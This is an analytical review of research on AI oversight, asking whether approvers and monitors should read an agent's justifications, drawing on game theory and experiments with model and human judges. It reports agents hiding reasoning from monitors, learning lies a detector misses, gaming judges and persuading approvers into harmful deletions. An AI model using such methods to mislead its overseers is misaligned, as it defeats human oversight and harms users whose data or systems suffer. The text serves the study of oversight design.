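Baker and colleagues studied this with reasoning traces in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to Cundy and Gleave in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a monitor penalized traces that revealed a plan to hack the reward, and the traces changed so as not to set it off. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) credits Baker and colleagues with showing that such penalties can improve performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour, but can also lead to encoded reasoning, in which the trace carries meaning the monitor cannot read.

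Once part of the reward depends on how a reasoning trace reads, the trace becomes like a justification, and training selects whatever wording the monitor lets through. That wording probably depends on what the monitor penalizes. According to the *Roadmap*, a monitor that penalizes certain topics may lead the model to discuss them in other ways, while one that penalizes anything suspicious or incomprehensible may push it to hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

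Cundy and Gleave looked for conditions under which penalties do produce honesty. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activations and used it to help label training data. An honest answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector caught a fixed share $p$ of lies, a lie would be worth on average

$$2(1-p)-p=2-3p$$

This is less than 1 whenever $p$ is above one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies would be enough if $p$ stayed fixed. But $p$ changes during training, because the model learns to tell the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave measured each detector on lies from a prepared dataset, then used it in training. When the training method had the model generate its own answers and learn from their scores, models trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of those lies ended up lying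 most of the time. In one case, the detector caught 57% and the model lied in 93% of its answers.

With a better detector, which caught 95% of the prepared lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers, even though an undetected lie still earned twice as much reward as the truth. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped, as did training on fixed pairs of answers, which gives it less chance to explore. Penalties can therefore work, though Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether these results would hold for much larger models.

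Step-level approval also requires the approver to score an action before seeing its results. The approver can check the note's claims about caches and permission before scoring the deletion, and can lower the score if they are false. The note promises that no service will fail, but the approver cannot test that forecast until after giving the score. Penalties in the score therefore cannot discourage an overconfident forecast unless the approver already has reason to doubt it.

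## When an interested party's advice is worth reading

Free information never hurts an ideal reasoner. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits the best-known proof to I. J. Good's 1967 paper and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's reasoner has exact probabilities, revises them correctly and picks the option with the highest expected value. If $u(d)$ is the worth of a decision $d$, such as approving or refusing, and $e$ is the evidence, then

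$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[u(d)\mid e]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[u(d)]$$

The left side is the average result of deciding after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the result of the best decision without it. The left side can't be smaller, because the reasoner can always ignore the evidence and make the same decision it would have made without it.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general version. If one source of information can be turned into another by adding noise or leaving something out, every decision-maker, whatever its goals, does at least as well with the original. An approver who sees the command and the note can ignore the note, so it should do at least as well as an approver who sees only the command.

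Of the 100 deletions in the earlier example, 80 are worth 1 unit each and the other 20 lose the owner 10 each. If the agent writes "only caches" on all 80 good requests and 5 of the bad ones, an approver who knows these rates approves all 85 and gains 80 − 50 = 30, compared with 0 for refusing everything. If the agent instead writes the phrase on 10 of the bad requests, approving all 90 yields 80 − 100 = −20. An approver who knows the rates then refuses them and gets 0, while one who believes the phrase loses 20.

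So the approver needs to know how often the phrase is false. With an unfamiliar agent, it may have only a rough idea, perhaps that the phrase appears on between 2 and 15 of the 20 bad requests. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoners with imprecise probabilities like these, at least under the plausible decision theories for them.

### How much a limited reader can gain

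Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate limits on what a monitor can learn from a reasoning trace. Their monitor reads the prompt $X$ and the trace $Z$, but not the agent's output $O$. It predicts some property $Y$ of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor with both prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the prompt alone. Then

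$$0\;\le\;\delta\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows the prompt. The lower limit on $\delta$ follows from Good's result, since an ideal monitor can ignore the trace.

If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points. This limit is useful only when the trace carries little information. For a yes-or-no property, the best guess from the prompt is right at least half the time, so the gain can't exceed 0.5 anyway, and above 0.125 nats the formula gives a limit higher than that.

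A trace can also be informative about the wrong thing. It might show which directory the agent is about to delete, but not whether anyone needs it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry some information about the output to help, but that this isn't sufficient.

A real monitor falls short of the ideal one. The difference in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O\mid X,Z)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(g(Y\mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y\mid X,O)\big)\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

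Here $\pi$ gives the true probabilities of the agent's possible outputs after this prompt and trace, and $q$ is the monitor's estimate of them. $g$ gives the true probability that an output has the property, and $v$ is the monitor's estimate of it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far an estimate is from the truth and is zero only when they match. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases.

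The information gap comes from misunderstanding what the agent says. An approver might read "tidy up the build area" without realising that the agent means a directory the whole team shares. The elicitation error comes from misjudging the agent's planned action, as when the approver knows exactly which directory the agent will delete but wrongly thinks that deleting it is harmless.

The limit on the shortfall grows with the square root of $\varepsilon$, so a designer has to cut $\varepsilon$ to a quarter to halve the limit. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the shortfall could be as much as 20 points, and a trace carrying 0.02 nats could add at most 20 points. A real monitor with the trace may therefore do worse than an ideal monitor without it.

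Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be a larger problem than the information gap with current models. For example, a misleading rationalization may distract the monitor, or instructions planted in the text may hijack it. If an agent hides its reasoning in code, the information gap may become larger. Using the agent's own model as the monitor closes that gap, but the monitor may then make the same mistakes as the agent about what is harmless.

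Unlike this monitor, a step-level approver sees the action. In the paper's model, $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that saw both would gain nothing from the trace. A real one might, according to the paper, because a trace can be easier to interpret than an output. In the disk-space case, though, the harm depends on what is in the directory, which the approver can't tell from the command. The upper limit on the gain still applies if $X$ is everything the approver sees apart from the note, $Z$ is the note and $Y$ is whether the deletion does harm. But the agent, which wants approval, then decides how much information the note carries.

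### Advice that costs nothing to give

Economists call communication cheap talk when messages are free to send and need not be true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims, and found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose the best fraction of a directory to delete, for the owner, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows this fraction but always prefers to delete 0.12 more. If the approver believed the exact figures the agent reported, the agent would overstate them. If the approver then subtracted 0.12 to correct for this, the agent would overstate them by more.

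A rougher report can still be credible. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, calculates that with a bias of 0.12 the agent can credibly report only whether the best fraction is below or above 0.26. The approver then deletes 0.13 or 0.63 of the directory, the midpoint of the reported range. When the best fraction is exactly 0.26, the agent would like to delete 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport which side of 0.26 the best fraction is on. With a bias of only 0.01, the agent can credibly distinguish seven ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can't credibly report anything.

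An approval decision is usually less favourable than this, because an agent rewarded only for approval always wants a yes. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives this as a case where every equilibrium is uninformative. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.) If one note won more approvals than another, the agent would attach it to every proposal, and the approver would learn nothing from it.

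The agent can still be informative about things it doesn't care about. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it can truthfully say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, an agent that needs to clear one of two directories and earns the same for either could credibly tell the approver which is safer. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows more generally that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the truth gains credibility by making its self-serving information less precise.

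Wolitzky questions how robust such arrangements are. If the agent earned slightly more reward for clearing one directory than another, it could recommend that directory for that reason alone.

### What the best persuader can achieve

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender more power by letting it choose in advance a rule for which message to send in each situation. The receiver knows the rule. In the paper's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to win convictions and must report the result honestly to a judge. The example's numbers apply equally well to an agent and an approver.

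Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals are safe, and the approver accepts a proposal when it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without any text from the agent, the approver refuses everything. The agent's best rule is to mark all 30 safe proposals "safe", along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A marked proposal is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the approver accepts it (in this model, ties go in the agent's favour).

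| Notes and approver | Accepted | Bad approvals | False rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Fully honest notes | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best persuader, approver knows its rule | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Every proposal marked "safe", approver believes it | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

An agent that persuades as well as possible gets twice as many approvals as an honest one would, and the approver makes as many errors as if it had refused everything. The 40 proposals without the mark are all unsafe, so the mark does carry information, but the agent adds false marks until they cancel the benefit to the approver. Reading therefore doesn't help a fully sceptical approver, and it leaves a credulous one worse off.

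The same thing happens with the 80 good deletions that gain 1 each and the 20 bad ones that lose 10 each. The approver needs to be at least 10/11 sure that a deletion is good before approving it. The best persuader marks all the good deletions and 8 of the bad ones for approval, so the owner gets 80 − 80 = 0. Fully honest notes would have yielded 80. If the approver also underestimates the harm of a bad deletion, the owner ends up worse off than with no deletions.

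Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can gain a sender more from a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows the sender's rule. However eloquent the agent is, it can't get such an approver to accept more than 60 of the 100 proposals.

Researchers disagree about whether cheap talk or Bayesian persuasion is the better model of a language model's advice. *Truthful AI Advisors* favours cheap talk, because such advisers usually write after seeing the input and can't bind themselves to a rule that others could verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favours Bayesian persuasion, on the grounds that training on human preferences shapes a model's text into the most persuasive signal.

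I think neither describes training against a fixed approver very well. In Bayesian persuasion, the agent stops at three false marks in seven because one more would make the approver distrust every mark. A fixed approver gives a phrase the same score however often the agent misuses it, so training can keep pushing the agent towards the last row of the table. If the designer retrains the approver on past mistakes, that phrase stops working, but training can then favour another.

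### When the approver can verify claims

An interested party has much less room to mislead if it can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman studied this case in separate 1981 papers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls the resulting argument "unraveling".

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of directory, and deleting them is worth 8, 4, −2 and −10 to the owner. The agent knows which kind it has and can attach a genuine file listing that proves it. The approver scores each request by estimating what the deletion is worth. If no agent attached a listing, every request would score 0, the average, so agents with the two best kinds would gain by attaching one. The approver would then score a request without a listing at −6, the average of −2 and −10, so an agent with the −2 kind would gain by attaching a listing too. Only agents with the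 worst kind would still omit the listing, so the approver could recognise that kind by its absence.

The agent reveals everything here even if it has no wish to be honest. But this argument holds only if the agent can prove what it knows without using any resources, the approver knows the agent has the information, the agent knows what the approver will like, and the approver treats a missing listing as bad news.

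An approver may not know whether the agent ever looked inside the directory. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that full truth-telling is not an equilibrium under this kind of doubt. An agent that found customers' uploads can leave out the directory listing and look like an agent that never checked. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it had.

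CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses another failure, in which the sender is unsure what its audience wants. A listing full of old logs might reassure one approver but alarm another who needs the logs for an audit, so the agent may do better to leave the listing out.

Readers also tend to be too trusting. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. A user who approves commands all day may get little such feedback, since the damage from many bad approvals only shows up later.

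Even if the approver is sceptical enough, the agent may control what evidence there is to disclose. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who openly chooses which test to run, sees the result privately, and can withhold it but not falsify it. The possible outcomes are the same as in their main model. Suppose the agent checks only whether any file in the directory has changed in the past month, and all the safe directories and three in seven of the unsafe ones pass. The agent can report every result truthfully and still get 60 of 100 proposals accepted, half of them unsafe. To prevent this, someone else has to decide what the agent must check.

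This approach works only for the disk-space note's claims about the directory's contents and the user's permission, because the agent has no comparable proof to attach for its forecast or its value judgement.

### How a trained agent differs from an economic sender

The senders in these models choose messages by working out how the receiver will respond. Training can produce similar messages without such reasoning, but it may not reach an equilibrium. Training may stop early, or the agent may never try the notes that would have worked best, so a trained agent can be more informative than the models predict. Training also doesn't force the approver to become sceptical, so the approver can do worse than the models predict.

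In the models, the receiver knows the sender's rule. This is often unrealistic with people, but a designer can run the same agent on thousands of requests with known answers and count how often each kind of note is false. Further training can make those counts outdated. Rare falsehoods are also hard to catch, and one might accompany a request to delete a customer database. If the agent writes a certain false note on one request in 1,000, a test of 500 requests will miss it about 61% of the time.

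Designers can also make commitments that a receiver in a cheap-talk model can't. They can fix a scoring rule in advance, or write the software so that the note never reaches the approver, since a person who has read a note can't reliably judge as if they hadn't. *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that when a sender's preferences don't depend on the truth, a receiver who can commit to a decision rule does at least as well if the sender knows more. So an agent's greater knowledge needn't be a reason to avoid reading its notes, provided the approver can use them as well as the model's receiver does.

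By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner gains nothing by committing to ignore free evidence, provided that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. In approval training, looking can change those facts, because the overseer's scores affect what the agent proposes next.

Suppose an approver without notes accepts 40% of unsafe proposals, and an approver with notes accepts only 30%. If the agent makes 20 unsafe proposals in every 100, notes reduce the bad approvals from 8 to 6. But if training then teaches the agent that a good note can get an unsafe proposal approved, and it starts making 40 unsafe proposals in every 100, the approver with notes makes 12 bad approvals. That is more than the original 8 without notes, even though the approver with notes still accepts a smaller share of unsafe proposals.

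This doesn't happen when approval decisions are never used in training. Apart from retries within a session, the agent makes the same proposals whether or not anyone reads its notes, so the value of showing the notes depends on whether they help the particular approver judge those proposals better.

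## Experiments on approvers who read justifications

An approver who reads the agent's notes may approve more often without getting better at telling safe deletions from harmful ones. Experiments therefore need to separate discriminability, which is how well the approver tells good actions from bad ones, from leniency, which is how readily it approves overall.

### Measuring discriminability and leniency

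Signal detection theory offers a way to do this. It treats the approver as forming an impression of how risky each proposal looks. Bad proposals look riskier on average, but the two groups overlap, and the approver rejects anything above some threshold. Two rates are enough to estimate how far apart the groups look and where the threshold lies. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of bad proposals that the approver rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of good ones that it rejects. Then

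$$d'=z(\mathrm{CRR})-z(\mathrm{IRR}),\qquad c=\tfrac12\big[z(\mathrm{CRR})+z(\mathrm{IRR})\big]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Discriminability, $d'$, is zero for an approver who can't tell good from bad. The criterion, $c$, is lower for an approver who accepts more readily.

Suppose an approver who sees only commands rejects 60% of bad deletions and 20% of good ones, but with the agent's notes rejects 40% of the bad ones and 9% of the good ones. Discriminability is 1.09 in both cases, so the notes have not made the approver better at recognising a bad deletion. The criterion $c$ falls from −0.29 to −0.80, which means the approver has become more lenient.

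Overall accuracy would make the results look better. If 10% of the deletions are bad, the share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 86%, because most deletions are good and the approver now accepts more of them. But the approver also lets through 60% of the bad deletions, up from 40%.

### Model judges and plausible explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied these measures to 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model judged whether an answer to a question about an image was right. Some questions were about medical images, some were about charts, and others were of a kind that tends to make models describe things that aren't there. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the explanations and the answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 were right. The judges saw the image but no reference answer. For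 each question, the researchers changed only the explanation.

A "plain" explanation was a short justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after answering, and a reasoning trace was the text it wrote while answering. For deliberate persuasion, the model rewrote the trace with one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. The two controls were generic text that sounded like an explanation but mentioned nothing specific, and a trace from a different question. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

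| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in $d'$ | Change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

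All three kinds of plausible explanation made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in discriminability ($d'$) runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the experiment found no clear change but can't exclude a modest one. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

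The explanations also changed confident verdicts. Judges called some of the wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 36–39% of those same answers when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given generic text.

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and the ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats reduced it by about 15 points, and adding a lot of information reduced it by about 14. Designers therefore shouldn't expect much protection from telling an agent to avoid rhetoric and just explain itself.

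The controls suggest that judges become lenient because an explanation supports the answer they are judging, not merely because one is present. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and a trace about another question made all 14 much stricter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two exceptions. Gemini became slightly stricter by about the same amount whether the text supported the answer or was generic, so the argument itself seems to have had little effect. With plain justifications, GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rejecting 38.5% of wrong answers (up from 28.1%) and 16.7% of right answers (down from 22.6%). But more than half of that gain in $d'$ also appeared with generic text, and in a second experiment on locating objects in images, plain justifications lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

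Many of the questions were hard for these judges, which answered only about half correctly on their own. Cai and colleagues also set the commercial models to their lowest level of reasoning. The hard questions and the low reasoning setting probably made the judges easier to sway, but neither accounts for the whole effect. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive text still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Plain justifications raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 14.1 points on a 100-point scale when the judges answered at once, and by 11.5 points when they reasoned step by step first.

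### Warning the judge

Cai and colleagues tried five countermeasures, each a single sentence added to the instructions, on ten of the judges. Without countermeasures, these judges rejected an average of 40.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 24.4% when they saw a persuasive one. Telling them that the explanation might bias them, or might be persuasive, raised the 24.4% rate by only about a point, and asking them to summarize the explanation first didn't help on average. Asking them to work out their own answer first raised the rate to 27.5%.

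An instruction to be conservative in accepting answers worked best, at 30.4%, but it also made the judges reject more right answers. In the clearest example, Gemma 3-12B, it raised the rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5% and of right answers from 9.8% to 24.8%. Discriminability calculated from these rates is 0.64 both with and without the instruction. The instruction countered the judge's leniency without changing how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones. InternVL3.5-8B hardly responded to the instruction, so a designer would have to test the instruction on the particular approver.

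### What greater leniency costs

An approver that refuses too many good actions should become more lenient. Whether it should do so by reading justifications depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm they do.

Suppose an approver judges 1,000 proposed actions as accurately as the average judge in Cai and colleagues' experiment judged answers. The table shows the errors it would make with and without plain justifications.

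| Bad proposals in 1,000 | Justification | Bad approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not shown | 57.6 | 209.7 |
| 100 | Shown | 70.3 | 113.4 |
| 10 | Not shown | 5.8 | 230.7 |
| 10 | Shown | 7.0 | 124.7 |

With 100 bad proposals, reading the justifications leads to about 13 more bad approvals and 96 fewer false rejections. Reading therefore pays only if a bad approval costs less than about 7.6 times as much as a false rejection. With 10 bad proposals, there are 1.3 more bad approvals and 106 fewer false rejections, and the break-even point rises to about 83. In general, if a share $p$ of proposals is bad and a bad approval costs $L$ times as much as a false rejection, reading pays when

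$$L<\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{0.233-0.126}{0.424-0.297}\approx 0.84\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This compares only two approvers, but the designer could also approve everything or refuse everything. With 100 bad proposals in 1,000, approving everything is the best of the four policies if $L$ is below about 3.8, and refusing everything is best if $L$ is above about 12. Reading the justifications is best only when $L$ is between 3.8 and 7.6. A deleted home directory is surely worse than a dozen needless refusals, so if one proposal in ten carried that risk, judges this weak shouldn't be approving deletions at all, with or without justifications.

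Even where reading justifications helps, instructing the approver to be more lenient might work just as well. If an approver kept its average discriminability without explanations, and only its threshold shifted by as much as it did with justifications, it would reject about 28.4% of bad proposals and 13.4% of good ones. With justifications, the rates were 29.7% and 12.6%. For 1,000 proposals with 100 bad ones, the justifications would prevent about one bad approval and seven false rejections compared with shifting the threshold alone, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty.

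Cai and colleagues didn't test an instruction to be more lenient, but other experiments show that wording can shift a model's threshold substantially. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers against a reference answer. More detailed instructions lowered the share of the judges' errors that were wrongful acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models themselves decide whether to refuse a request. The type of instruction accounted for about 29% of the variation in response bias ($c$) left unexplained by other measured factors, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability ($d'$).

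If justifications only make the approver more lenient, the designer can get the same result by instructing the approver to be more lenient, which also gives the agent nothing to optimize. The case for showing justifications therefore depends on whether they help the approver better distinguish actions it should approve from those it should reject.

### Justifications compared with more reasoning

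Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of whether justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. For each group they calculate the share that a rater judges correctly with the justification, and then take the average:

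$$v_{\mathrm{bal}}=\tfrac14\big(v_{\mathrm{FP}}+v_{\mathrm{TN}}+v_{\mathrm{FN}}+v_{\mathrm{TP}}\big)$$

Without a justification, the rater accepts some wrong answers (false positives, FP) and rejects others (true negatives, TN). It also rejects some right answers (false negatives, FN) and accepts others (true positives, TP). Because each of these four groups counts equally, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however often the agent is right. The score rises when justifications correct the rater's mistakes and falls when they spoil judgments that would have been correct. It doesn't show leniency separately, so a designer would still want to see the scores for the four groups.

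Zhu and colleagues ran a small study to check that models could stand in for people as raters, using 40 competition-style mathematics problems, three model raters and 19 undergraduates. The study's figures are plain accuracy, not $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$.

| What the rater had | Model raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.550 | 0.836 |
| Answer and justification | 0.848 | 0.809 |
| Answer only, with room to reason | 0.850 | |
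| Answer and justification, with room to reason | 0.908 | |

A justification helped the models a lot when they had to answer immediately, but letting them reason for up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) without one helped just as much, and having both helped slightly more. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers chose half of the problems for having been misjudged by models answering quickly. The students already did well without a justification and did slightly worse with one, but the difference was only about four judgments out of 152, which is weak evidence that the justifications hurt.

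The comparison matters to designers because they can give an approver more time to reason without requiring it to trust the agent. But a mathematics problem contains everything needed to check its answer, while approving an action can depend on facts that extra reasoning can't supply, such as the contents of a directory the approver has never opened.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two open-weight models through successive stages of training, which greatly improved the models' accuracy but left $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ roughly flat. For one of them, Tulu 3.1-8B, they looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters would have accepted without a justification. When shown the model's justifications, raters rejected 71.7% of such answers after the model was trained on example responses, and 60.2% after further training on pairs of preferred and less preferred responses.

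Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the text around wrong answers more fluent and so removes signs of error. That fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that RLHF made a model's arguments more consistent without making its answers more accurate. Problem difficulty could also be part of the explanation, because a better model fails on harder problems, where errors may be harder to spot whatever the text is like.

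Rewriting the justifications in a simpler, more structured or more professional style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the least confident ones sound less certain. The rewrites that did help added information. In mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternative solutions and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09.

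### When explanations make judges stricter

Plausible text doesn't always make a judge more lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations broke exactly one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. Each recommendation came either alone or with an account of how the assistant had reached it. The longest account said that the assistant had specifically rechecked the criterion that mattered, a claim that was false when the recommendation was wrong.

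The judges rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no account and 100% when they saw the most detailed one. But the accounts also made them reject more of the right recommendations. The rate of these false rejections rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model and barely changed in the two most capable models, both versions of Claude Opus. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the judges cited the difficulty of matching a review to a restaurant in about 60% of the false rejections. Adding the names removed that complaint, but the susceptible models still rejected more right recommendations as the accounts grew longer.

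The visible evidence probably explains why these judges kept catching errors. They only had to find one review, whereas Cai and colleagues' judges had to interpret an image. Chen and colleagues also used different text, generated from templates that said the assistant had checked each criterion but didn't describe what it had found. In that respect it resembled the generic text that made Cai and colleagues' judges slightly stricter. A note saying "I have carefully verified this directory" might therefore make an approver suspicious, while one saying that a build script recreates every file in it might win approval even if the script doesn't exist.

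*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests how judges of agents' work respond to a bare assertion that the agent succeeded or failed. On four of five sets of tasks, assertions of failure misled judges more often than assertions of success. But an agent seeking approval will only assert success, and such assertions led judges to pass between 5% and 36% of the failures they had otherwise identified correctly, depending on the tasks.

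### People who read explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. High school graduates judged solutions to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the solutions were wrong, and participants earned more for correct judgments. Each condition had 25 participants.

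| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues are more favourable to one-sided explanations and reasoning traces than their conclusion that these persuade people without informing them. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, so $d'$, calculated from these rates, rises from about 0.16 to 0.44. With a reasoning trace, acceptance of wrong answers didn't rise. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The study supports running a larger trial of arguments on both sides more strongly than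 it supports the claim that one-sided arguments do no good.

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helps them. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful more often than any other kind, in 83% of cases. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted about 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgments were correct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, people who used an AI system to check claims reported using its explanations somewhat more when the system was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

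Sometimes people hardly read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. To test attention, the explanation in one task contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, and in 44.8% of all cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Average accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after participants saw the suggestions. That average includes a group who saw no explanations, so much of the gain may have come from the suggestions themselves.

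### From judging answers to approving actions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same problems in three studies of people overseeing an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, each with 12 participants. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the browser showed only two. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

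Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried different ways of summarizing the agent's work. When the result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. In the last study, a new interface based on that list helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it left them more confident when they missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent were also often very sure of its work while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

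*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that changing an agent's reasoning text, but not its actions or observations, can lead models judging the agent to pass web tasks it failed.

These participants and models judged work that was already done, but a step-level approver has to judge a deletion before it happens. The disk-space note's claims about the directory's contents and the user's permission are most like the answers in these experiments, because each is already true or false. None of the experiments tests whether a justification helps an approver assess the forecast about services or the judgement in the note that the space is worth the risk.

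The approver of a deletion may also know much less than these judges did. Cai and colleagues' judges could see the image, so an explanation could direct their attention but couldn't give them new evidence. A note about an unopened directory can provide new evidence. An honest note might therefore improve discriminability far more than the explanations did in that experiment, but a false one would also be harder to catch. Other studies separate these effects by showing judges the evidence without the argument. Anthropic's comparison of different inputs to its own automated approver is closer to approving real commands.

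Wrong answers made up about half of the cases in these experiments, but bad actions are probably much rarer at a working approval gate. The calculation for 1,000 proposals assumes that rejection rates don't change as bad proposals become rarer, but a person who has seen hundreds of harmless requests in a row may well start reading less carefully.

The explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment also came from a model that hadn't trained against these judges, so the results are most relevant to a gate whose decisions never feed back into training. Under approval training, the agent can learn which text wins approval from its particular approver, as Kenton and colleagues' agent did when it began writing commentary in the judge's own voice. Such an agent might discover text that works better than plain explanations, even though 41 known persuasion techniques did not.

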